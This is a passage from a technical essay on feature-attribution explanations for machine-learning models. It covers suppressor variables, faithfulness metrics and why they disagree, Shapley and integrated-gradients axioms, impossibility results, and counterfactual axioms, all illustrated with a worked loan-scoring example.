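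But "explain the model, not the world" does not settle the question either, because the third meaning in the table is about the model's outputs, yet its truth depends on the data. With the same two weights, it would be true if X1 and X2 were independent. Both sides would accept the sentence "the model adds X2 to cancel it out of X1" as accurate, but a single number beside X2 cannot express it.

The loan example shows what could go wrong if a lender applied the property strictly. The lender's formula adds 2.5 points for recent inquiries, but we cannot tell from the formula alone whether people with inquiries default more often. Suppose they do not, because people with delinquencies seldom seek new credit and the two effects happen to cancel out. The property would then exclude the inquiries from the explanation, so the applicant could not learn from it that clearing the delinquency would not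 be enough for approval unless the inquiries were cleared too. Wilming and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation and consider it largely irrelevant in practice. That may be so, but the applicant is asking about the lender's model, and here the model's formula is the better guide.

### When no single feature carries the information

A more general problem is that the property applies to one feature at a time. Ewald and colleagues consider two fair coins, with a target that is 1 if they land differently and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it. An explanation with this property could not give importance to either coin, even if the model being explained is always right because it uses both.

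Another test is whether a feature adds information once the other features are known. Both coins pass, but so does the suppressor, because X2 determines Y when X1 is −1. So neither kind of association includes the coins but excludes X2. Ewald and colleagues warn that no single importance score can reveal more than one kind of association. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such scores, notes that scores based on prediction error measure reliance under a particular way of removing features, not statistical dependence in general.

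The property also does not determine how large a score should be. Features in real data are seldom perfectly unrelated to the target, and the property permits any score for a feature with even the slightest association. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score in such cases is unclear.

### Pattern methods

Work on suppressors has also led to new explanation methods, such as the Pattern method for linear models, which Haufe and other researchers introduced in 2014. It replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across the data. If w is the list of weights and Σ is the matrix of covariances between the features, the new scores are Σw. In the example, the weights are (1, 1) and the Pattern scores are (1, 0), so the suppressor gets a score of 0.

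The method uses the model's output instead of the true value of Y. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), who extend it to other kinds of model in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, say that using the true values would explain the task instead of the model. So even researchers who want explanations to be true of the data keep a link to the model. The extension, PatternLocal, starts from a simple linear approximation of the model around one case, such as LIME produces. It then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output among similar cases in the data.

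One test of PatternLocal used a problem like the two coins, with noise added to both features and a third feature that contained only that noise. LIME, SHAP and the model's gradient all gave the third feature substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal still scored the first two features, which is surely right because the label depends on the signals inside them. But neither feature is associated with the label on its own, so this result violates the statistical association property.

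### Benchmarks with known answers

With artificial data, researchers can decide in advance which features are associated with the target. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels, at several signal strengths. The signal that separated the two classes was in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class was in the upper left and upper right. A linear model could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, so the upper right pixels were suppressors.

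Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a pixel containing the signal above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. The Pattern method and two versions of it for neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to 1 at the strongest signal. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, which contained signal and no distractor.

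Harder problems produced less clear results. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) compared 16 methods on images of 64 × 64 pixels, with 40,000 images for each task. The models had to distinguish four-block shapes, like those in Tetris, against various backgrounds. No method was best overall, and PatternNet did poorly on most of the non-linear tasks. When neighbouring background pixels were correlated, nearly all the methods did worse on two of the tasks than a simple edge-detection filter, which uses only the image and so cannot explain anything about the model.

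The shapes were partly responsible, since their sharp outlines are easy for a filter to find. When Gjølbye and colleagues used brain scans with artificial lesions, which have less distinct edges, the filters lost their advantage. Visibility also affects the explanation methods themselves. *Feature salience* (2026) describes an experiment with translucent watermarks, which indicated the class in one version of the data and were noise in another. The importance the methods gave to parts of an image depended mostly on how visible those parts were, and much less on what the model had learned about them. A method can therefore do well on a benchmark because the right answer is easy to see.

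The known answers record where the researchers put the signal, not how the trained model used it. If a model relies on background pixels to remove noise, a map that shows this scores lower. Clark and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of the signal, and they chose measures that penalise a map less for omitting important pixels than for highlighting unimportant ones. One of their tasks also departs from the original property, because it counts pixels as important even though no single pixel reveals the class. Each shape is equally often bright and dark in both classes, so the researchers decide which pixels are important from how they constructed the data. They warn that an overly strict benchmark could lead people to reject a method that would serve its purpose.

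A method can also score well when its explanations barely differ from case to case. In the 2021 experiments, Wilming and colleagues noticed that the maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for single images closely matched their maps for the whole dataset, and barely resembled the images they were meant to explain. This didn't lower their scores, because the signal was in the same place in every image. With a method like this, an applicant who asked why the lender refused their loan would get much the same explanation as everyone else.

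## Why do tests of faithfulness disagree about the same explanation?

When nobody has planted a right answer in the data, researchers usually test an explanation by changing the input and recording what the model does. If the explanation lists the delinquency, for example, they remove it from the file and look at the new score. The tests differ in what they remove, what they replace it with and which result counts in the explanation's favour, so they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even for a model as small as the one in the loan example.

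### Scoring a list of reasons

Let s(x) be the model's score for the input x, where a higher score means stronger support for the output that needs explaining. For a rationale R, which names features without giving them numbers, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measurements in 2020:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much removing the features in R lowers the score, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is how much removing everything except R lowers the score. Here a smaller drop is better, because a good rationale should be enough on its own to keep the score high.

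DeYoung's team worked with text, so they removed a feature by deleting a word, and their score was a probability. In the loan example, removing a feature means giving it the reference applicant's value, and the score is in log-odds. Using log-odds instead of probability does not change which of two rationales does better on either measurement, because the log-odds rise whenever the probability does.

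| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and U | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| D and Q | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| H and U | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Delinquency and utilisation together do better on comprehensiveness than delinquency and inquiries (7 versus 5.5), because resetting utilisation to its baseline removes all 4 points of H·U. They do worse on sufficiency, where lower is better (6.5 versus 4), because high utilisation adds nothing without a short history.

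One-at-a-time attribution gives history and utilisation the two largest numbers, but the pair has the lowest comprehensiveness of all six pairs because both numbers include the same 4 points.

### Scoring the numbers

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the numbers in an attribution:

infidelity(φ) = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attribution numbers and I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input. The product φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, calculated by multiplying each feature's number by the change in that feature and adding the results. The square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops, so lower is better.

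The average depends on which changes the tester chooses. In the loan example, each replaced feature goes from 1 to 0, so the predicted drop is the sum of the replaced features' numbers. The next table shows the infidelity of both attributions when the tester replaces one, two, three or four features at a time and averages over all sets of that size.

| Features replaced at once | Split (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | One-at-a-time (4, 4, 3, 2.5) |
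|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

The definition of infidelity does not specify how many features to replace, and that number changes which attribution scores best. When single features are replaced, the split attribution predicts a drop of 2 for the history and for the utilisation, but the actual drop is 4 each time. Its squared errors across the four features are 4, 4, 0 and 0, which average 2, while the one-at-a-time attribution has no error. When all four features are replaced together, the actual drop is 9.5. The split attribution predicts exactly that, while the one-at-a-time attribution predicts 13.5 and has a squared error of 16. When pairs are replaced, the two attributions tie, and a compromise between them, (3, 3, 3, 2.5), has a lower average squared error than either, at 1.33.

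The two zeros in the table are less impressive than they look. A tester who replaces one feature at a time repeats the calculation that produced the one-at-a-time attribution, so that attribution cannot fail the test. Haufe and colleagues complain that many explanation methods have no stated problem to solve beyond their own algorithm, "leading to circularity where the method defines the problem it solves". A faithfulness metric can also be circular if it makes the same comparisons as a method it is supposed to judge.

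Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues in 2020, replaces random sets of features of a fixed size. It then measures the correlation between the drops in the model's output and the total attributions of the replaced features, so the totals need only rise and fall with the drops, not equal them. With single features, the one-at-a-time attribution has a correlation of 1 and the split attribution has −0.75. With pairs, the correlations are −0.34 and 0.45, even though the two attributions have the same infidelity on the same six pairs.

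Other metrics use only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. A deletion curve tracks the score as the tester removes features from the most to the least important, and an early fall is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and tracks the score as the tester restores features in the same order, so an early rise is better. Deleting in the one-at-a-time order (H, U, D, Q) takes the loan score from 9.5 to 5.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 0. Deleting in the split order (D, Q, H, U) takes it to 6.5, 4, 0 and 0. A tester who stopped after one deletion would favour the one-at-a-time order, but one who went further would favour the split order.

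Shanklin and colleagues constructed another model with four features in which a different one of three attributions ranks best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The attribution with a perfect infidelity of 0 ranks last on the other two measures. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not a strange one.

### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

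The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. One test used a neural network that classified 4,937 criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending, using seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, possibly because more features can be ranked in more ways. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when the features were large segments of the image instead of single pixels.

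In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations. They often picked the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, or the explanation that matched their intuition. Fourteen of them had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used a personal rule, such as a favourite method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring fidelity. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups, twelve people in total, in their headline figure of 86%.

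Measurements of fidelity have proved unreliable. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested these measurements in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using checks that psychologists apply to questionnaires. They trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs and used four explanation methods to map the important pixels. As a control, they added an edge detector, which ignores the network.

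They scored the maps on 10,000 photographs, using deletion curves and the correlation between each pixel's importance and the effect of changing it. When they removed the most important pixels first, either SHAP or a method called gradient × input scored best, depending on whether they replaced pixels with random colours or the average colour. When they removed the least important pixels first, where a slower fall in the model's output is better, the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition scored best, and gradient × input scored worst.

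Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for random orders. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the best metric reached 0.48. The metrics may not be at fault for this, because a method may really be more faithful on photographs of frogs than on photographs of ships. A test that scores an edge detector above SHAP is harder to defend. The edge detector probably scores well because it gives little importance to large blocks of a single colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that would help to identify the object. The experiment used one network and one task, and Tomsett and colleagues offer it as proof that metrics can fail, not as an estimate of how often they do.

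Four years later, a team at the bank Capital One found a similar problem with data in tables. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, used one artificial and four public datasets. They combined three explanation methods with four choices of reference input, added random explanations for comparison, and ranked the results on three metrics:

- a deletion test that tracks how much the model's performance falls (ablation);
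- the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which adds random noise to the top-ranked features and measures how much the output changes;
- a measure of how closely a set of explanations resembles the other sets.

The rankings showed "little consensus". For a network that classified emails as spam or not, the reference input that ranked first on PGI changed twice as more and more features were altered. With one kind of noise, random numbers scored better on PGI than a real explanation did.

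Barr and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew which sets of explanations were better. They took correct explanations for a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them between cases. A good metric's score should get steadily worse as that share grows, but only the deletion test's score did. An applicant who receives a stranger's explanation has a worse one, whatever an attribution is supposed to mean, so differing interpretations can't explain PGI's failure.

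*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, by Chan, Kong and Guanqing, also found that metrics rank explanations in conflicting ways. It proposed judging metrics partly by how often they rank a faithful explanation above a random one. This test can expose a poor metric, but passing it doesn't show that a metric can rank the two loan attributions correctly, because neither is random.

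A more recent study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), found the same kinds of disagreement. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's most important feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh for SHAP. The rank correlation of the eight shared features was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few features.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) compared two yes-or-no metrics on language models' explanations of their answers to common-sense questions. The metrics disagreed in 48% of cases on average across four models, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

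### Inputs the model has never seen

As in the suppressor example, most of these tests feed the model inputs that do not occur naturally. If a tester changes only the length of the credit history in a lender's file, the file may then describe someone with twenty years of credit whose oldest account is six months old. A photograph with hundreds of grey dots and a sentence with every third word missing are just as artificial.

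Training fits a model to real files but does not determine what it should output for an impossible one. A large drop in the score might mean that the model relied on the credit history, or that it responds erratically to contradictory files. The tester cannot tell which from the drop alone. The small loan formula avoids this problem because it treats every combination of values the same way, but a neural network is not guaranteed to.

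A less drastic replacement helps only partly. A tester can blur part of a photograph instead of blacking it out, or use values from a similar applicant. But Tomsett and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance which replacement will keep the input within the range the model learned. They add that giving every pixel along an outline the average colour changes the outline's contrast but does not remove the outline, so a replacement can also leave information behind.

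Another approach, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the supposedly important pixels from every training image and trains a new model of the same design on the result. The altered images are familiar to the new model, so a large loss of accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels mattered. However, ROAR scores an explanation method across a whole dataset, so it gives no score for the explanation that one applicant received. It also tests a different model from the one being explained. The new model may do well by using features that the old one ignored, even if the old one used the deleted pixels.

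Whether an artificial input is a flaw in a test depends on what the explanation claims, as in the dispute over suppressors. A claim about the model's formula covers every input the formula accepts, including applicant files that could never exist. Such files are the wrong evidence for a claim about realistic applicants, even if the metric is perfectly reliable.

### A common form for the metrics

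Shanklin and colleagues argue that choices of this kind account for most of the disagreement between metrics. They show this by writing eight metrics in a single form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of e = A over ω drawn from ν of [ℓ(ω; s)]

In the formula, e is the explanation and each ω is a comparison between the original input and a changed one. A faithfulness specification consists of the three choices the formula leaves open. The distribution ν determines which comparisons the tester makes. The assessment ℓ scores each comparison by how well the model's response fits the explanation. The aggregation A combines these scores into a single number, usually their mean.

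To keep the choices separate, Shanklin and colleagues set four conditions. The tester may not use the model's responses to decide which comparisons to make. The assessment may use nothing from the model except its scores for the original and changed inputs. Better results on individual comparisons may never lower the combined score. Finally, the explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment, since otherwise every explanation would get the same score.

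Infidelity, for example, draws a change I, compares x with x − I, scores the comparison by the negative squared prediction error, and averages the scores. The negative sign makes higher scores better. The other reconstructions also rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original metrics do.

| Metric | Change to the input | Result in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen change | The attribution predicts the drop in the score |
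| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Larger attribution totals go with larger drops |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | The score falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Remove the top-ranked features step by step | The score falls early |
| PGI | Add noise to the top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction |
| Sufficiency | Remove everything but the rationale | The score stays high |
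| Insertion | Restore the top-ranked features step by step | The score recovers early |
| PGU, the counterpart of PGI | Add noise to the other features | The score stays the same |

When the results are written this way, the conflict between the two loan rationales mostly disappears. Comprehensiveness tests whether the score depends on the named features, and sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce it on their own. It is true both that correcting the delinquency and the utilisation would lower the score by 7 and that the delinquency and the inquiries are enough for a refusal. These statements seem to conflict only when someone treats both as measures of "faithfulness" and asks which rationale is more faithful.

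### An unfinished requirement or a faulty instrument?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why metrics for the same quality can disagree. People may have competing ideas of what the quality is, as they do with fairness. They may share one idea but fill in the details differently for different uses. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors, like two thermometers in the same room.

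Shanklin and colleagues place faithfulness in the middle category. They argue that all eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, because each compares a claim with the model's scores. The metrics differ in what the claim is, which inputs it covers and how strictly it must hold. Each reconstruction reproduces its metric exactly, so measurement error cannot explain these differences, and the metrics must define different quantities.

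They also give an argument that doesn't depend on the functional. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and an attribution or a rationale doesn't come with one. The number 4 beside "utilisation" could be a prediction about what happens when utilisation alone changes, a share of a total or a place in a ranking. Requiring an explanation to be faithful means requiring its claim to be true, but it doesn't specify the claim, so someone has to do that before anyone can test the explanation.

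The second argument is more convincing. The tests share a standard of accuracy partly because the conditions on the functional admit only metrics that use the model's scores on original and changed inputs. Someone who believes that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal steps would reject that standard, and their test would not fit the functional. Haufe and colleagues' requirement that an important feature be associated with the target would not fit it either. These look like rival ideas of accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such rivals could exist and limit their conclusion to behavioural tests of attributions and rationales for single predictions.

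The argument that these disagreements are not measurement error is also too hasty. A metric can define a quantity exactly and still not measure what anyone wanted to know, just as the number of umbrellas on a street is a poor measure of rainfall. Capital One's shuffled explanations and the success of the edge detector are better explained as faults in the measures themselves. Shanklin and colleagues leave some room for this, since they accept that the choice of reference input may be a matter of meaning in one setting and of approximation in another. Disagreement between two metrics therefore does not show that both are legitimate. Each must first pass tests that any interpretation of the explanation would support, such as scoring an applicant's own explanation above a stranger's.

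Even a complete specification falls short of a criterion, because it ranks explanations but sets no pass mark. A comprehensiveness of 7 is better than 5.5, but neither the formula nor the functional determines whether 5.5 is a pass. Here the lender's cut-off of 5 can serve as the threshold. Removing either rationale brings the score below 5 and changes the decision to approval, so both pass a test of dependence. Only the rationale made up of the delinquency and the inquiries keeps the score above 5 by itself, so only that one passes a test of sufficiency. Two people who had agreed on the claim, the reference applicant and the cut-off would have to reach the same verdict. Many models have no such natural threshold, for example those that output a price or a paragraph.

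The same gap appears in reasons that a language model writes in sentences, which the reconstructions do not cover. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examined whether models acknowledged hints planted in their questions. In a typical unclear case, the model writes that a professor suggested answer B and that its own analysis also led to B. A keyword search counted this as an acknowledgement because the text mentioned the hint. A second language model, acting as judge, did not count it because the text did not give the hint as a reason for the answer. Both readings are reasonable, and better software would not show which is right. The measured rate of faithfulness varied by 12.9 percentage points between classifiers.

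Researchers often recommend using several metrics. Tomsett and colleagues did so in 2019, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that researchers should report the disagreements between them. Sun likewise concludes that no single metric is enough for every task. This is sensible for a researcher comparing methods, but a lender has to send one notice, and a combined score still requires someone to choose how to combine the metrics. If an auditor subtracts sufficiency from comprehensiveness, the delinquency and the inquiries score higher than the delinquency and the utilisation, by 1.5 to 0.5. If the auditor counts comprehensiveness twice, the delinquency and the utilisation score higher, by 7.5 to 7.

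## Do axioms determine the correct attribution?

Another way to choose between two attributions is to decide, before running any test, which properties, called axioms, an acceptable attribution must have. If only one method satisfies all the axioms, anyone who accepts them must accept that method's attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) took this approach in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or the side effects of unnatural inputs.

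### Four axioms with one solution

The best-known axioms come from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a jointly earned payoff among players, which here are the features. Let v(S) be the loan score when the features in the set S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's, counted from the reference applicant's score. Let N be the set of all features and φᵢ the number that feature i receives. The axioms are:

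- Efficiency: the numbers add up to the whole difference between the two applicants, so Σφᵢ = v(N).
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same number. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Null player: a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Linearity: the numbers for a weighted sum of two scores are the same weighted sum of their separate numbers, so φ(av + bw) = aφ(v) + bφ(w).

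Linearity lets us treat the three parts of 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q separately. In 3·D, only the delinquency makes a difference, so the other features are null players and get 0, and by efficiency the delinquency gets all 3 points. The inquiries get 2.5 in the same way. In 4·H·U, the delinquency and the inquiries get 0 because they are null players. The history and the utilisation are interchangeable, since neither adds anything without the other, so they split the 4 points equally. Adding the parts gives (2, 2, 3, 2.5), the split attribution.

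Shapley's general proof works in the same way, because any v is a weighted sum of simple games in which a group of players earns 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise. With n features, the solution is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula gives the same average over orders as the split attribution.

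The one-at-a-time attribution, (4, 4, 3, 2.5), satisfies symmetry, null player and linearity, and fails only efficiency. Sundararajan and colleagues, who call efficiency "completeness", consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as an insurer does when setting a premium. The case for efficiency is weaker for a lender who only approves or refuses applications, and an applicant who wants to know which single correction would help most does not need the numbers to add up to the total. The axioms are therefore a reason to prefer the split attribution only for someone who already wants to divide a total.

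### Integrated gradients

The Shapley value changes features one at a time. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, changes them all together, moving in a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x and adding up the model's sensitivity to each feature on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the loan example, all four features equal α when the file is a fraction α of the way along the path. The score's sensitivity to the history is then 4α, which averages to 2 over the path. The sensitivities to the delinquency and the inquiries stay at 3 and 2.5, so the result is again (2, 2, 3, 2.5).

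The method satisfies completeness, linearity, a null-player rule and a form of symmetry. It also satisfies two axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues treat as fundamental. "Sensitivity" requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. The gradient at the input fails this. If a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at 2 is 0, even though the feature accounts for the whole change in output. "Implementation invariance" requires two models with the same output for every input to get the same attributions. Anyone who thinks a faithful explanation should distinguish a lender who multiplies from one who looks up the same answer in a table would have to reject this axiom.

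The two methods can disagree. Suppose the loan formula contained 4·H²·U instead of 4·H·U. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, all 16 possible files would keep their scores, and the Shapley value would still give the history and the utilisation 2 each. Integrated gradients would give them 2.67 and 1.33, because it also depends on files with values between 0 and 1, which no applicant can have. Sundararajan and colleagues give another example of such a disagreement, and concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

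The original proof that integrated gradients was unique also failed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) traces part of the problem to a theorem borrowed from economics about sharing a project's cost. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, but a model's score can fall as a feature's value rises.

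*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the claim with additional axioms. One forbids negative attributions when no step from the reference towards the input lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the null-player rule are averages over paths from the reference to the input on which no feature moves backwards. The Shapley value and integrated gradients are both averages of this kind. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need further axioms to single out integrated gradients, and someone who prefers the Shapley value can reject them.

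### Choices the axioms leave open

The Shapley axioms give a unique answer only after someone has chosen v, including the reference applicant. Our reference applicant has a long credit history and low utilisation. The lender could instead have chosen another approved applicant with no delinquency, no recent inquiries, and at most one of the other two adverse features (a short credit history and high utilisation). Every such applicant scores 0, so there would still be 9.5 points to explain.

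| Reference applicant | Attribution (H, U, D, Q) | Two largest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Long history, low utilisation | (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Short history, low utilisation | (0, 4, 3, 2.5) | Utilisation, delinquency |
| Long history, high utilisation | (4, 0, 3, 2.5) | History, delinquency |

All three attributions satisfy all four axioms. If the reference applicant also has a short history, the history cannot account for any of the difference, and the utilisation gets all 4 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar change with a product of two features and treats both results as valid answers to different questions. SHAP usually averages over many reference inputs, but someone has to choose the population. If the first two applicants in the table were equally common, the average would be (1, 3, 3, 2.5).

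No method can avoid this choice by omitting the reference. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose a model outputs 5 for every input. No feature affects the output, so every feature's attribution must be 0. But without a reference to subtract, the attributions would have to add up to 5.

The meaning of zero depends on how the data is coded, so setting every feature to zero is not necessarily a neutral choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that uses gender. The zero reference is a woman if 1 stands for male and a man if 1 stands for female. The two codings produce different attributions even though the models are equivalent.

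Someone also has to decide what it means to remove a feature. The observational version of the Shapley value, where v(S) is the average output for people who share the applicant's values for the features in S, gave credit to body mass index in a model that did not use it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a more extreme example in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, where the model's output is y² and does not depend on x. Almost everyone in the data has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. Either value is enough to identify that case, so x and y each get half the difference between its output of 25 and the average of about 2.5.

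The null-player axiom still holds here, because it is about v, and v changes when x becomes known. But someone who reads that the method satisfies the axiom will probably expect the axiom to hold for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They recommend filling in missing features from a single reference input, as we did for the loan, because the axioms then apply to the model itself.

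Shapley values also depend on which of the model's outputs we explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that switching between a model's probability, log-odds and yes-or-no decision could change which feature was most important and whether a feature counted for or against the outcome. If we explain the lender's decision instead of the score, counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0, the Shapley values are (1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3). The delinquency no longer ranks above the inquiries, because each changes the decision in the same number of orders.

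### What a correct attribution cannot reveal

Suppose everyone agrees on the reference, the removal method and the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what we can then infer from a feature's number about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output. Its main theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. "Linear" has a weaker meaning here than in Shapley's axioms. It requires only that, if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP are both complete and linear in this sense.

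The two axioms are compatible, and the theorem is about the methods that satisfy both. Later work sometimes misstates this result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, describes it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

An example with one feature shows the reason for the limit. Suppose two lenders measure utilisation as a percentage and add its effect to the rest of the score. The reference applicant is at 20% and the refused applicant at 80%. At the first lender, the effect rises steadily from 0 at 20% to 4 at 80%, and keeps rising. At the second, it rises from 0 at 20% to 6 at 60%, then falls to 4 at 80% and keeps falling. Utilisation gets 4 points at both lenders because completeness depends only on the two endpoints. But if the refused applicant paid off a little debt, their score would fall at the first lender and rise at the second.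 The second curve would be an odd lending policy, but a trained network could learn one like it.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs always exist if the class of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution number, some model has both. They express the consequence as a limit on what a person can infer from the attribution:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

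Suppose the person must decide whether the model's output is rising or falling. Specificity is the chance of being right when the output is rising, and sensitivity is the chance of being right when it is falling. Each is measured on the model where the person does worst. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. Under the theorem, no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

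The theorem requires models that can vary freely near the input and follow simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. It also requires some reference inputs to lie outside that neighbourhood and features to take more than a few values. It does not apply to linear models or to our loan formula, which has yes-or-no features. Bilodeau and colleagues left the observational version of SHAP to future work.

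A worst case may be rare, so they also looked at average performance. For one simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit approvals. For each feature tested, they checked whether the attribution showed which direction would raise the output, and whether it showed that the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on data in tables, but every method performed close to chance on images.

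The gradient still reliably shows whether the model is sensitive to a small enough change, and complete and linear attributions still give the right answer for linear models. For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of the models that respond to small changes in ten pixels, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In the loan example, the table of scores with features restored comes from querying the model directly, and it already answers the applicant's question without any attribution.

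### Axioms for counterfactual explanations

Axioms can also apply to explanations without numbers. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proposes nine axioms for methods that explain how a decision could have been different. These explanations are sets of feature values that the input would need either to lose or to gain.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
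| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the input has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by every input with that decision |
| Sceptical validity | Replacing all the named values changes the decision, whatever the new values are |
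| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the input lacks |
| Strong validity | Every input with the named values gets a different decision |
| Weak validity | Putting the named values into this input changes its decision |

They prove that seven combinations of these axioms are impossible to satisfy together. For example, no method can satisfy success, non-triviality and coreness for every model. In the loan example, no adverse feature appears in every refused file. The lender would refuse someone with a delinquency and inquiries alone, and also someone with every adverse feature except the delinquency. A method limited to values that all refused files share would therefore have no values to include in its explanation.

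Success, novelty and strong validity also conflict. Suppose both coins show heads in the model that checks whether two coins match. Turning over one coin changes the result, but "the first coin shows tails" does not guarantee a mismatch, because the other coin could also show tails. Specifying tails for both coins guarantees a match. So no set of new values guarantees a mismatch.

Amgoud and Cooper also prove which combinations are possible and identify five families of methods, each defined by the axioms its members satisfy.

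| Axioms | Explanations they allow |
|---|---|
| Coreness and non-triviality | Values that every input with this decision has |
| Feasibility and sceptical validity | Values of this input whose replacement always changes its decision |
| Strong validity | Values that rule out this decision for any input |
| Novelty and strong validity | New values that rule out this decision for any input |
| Novelty and weak validity | New values that change the decision for this input |

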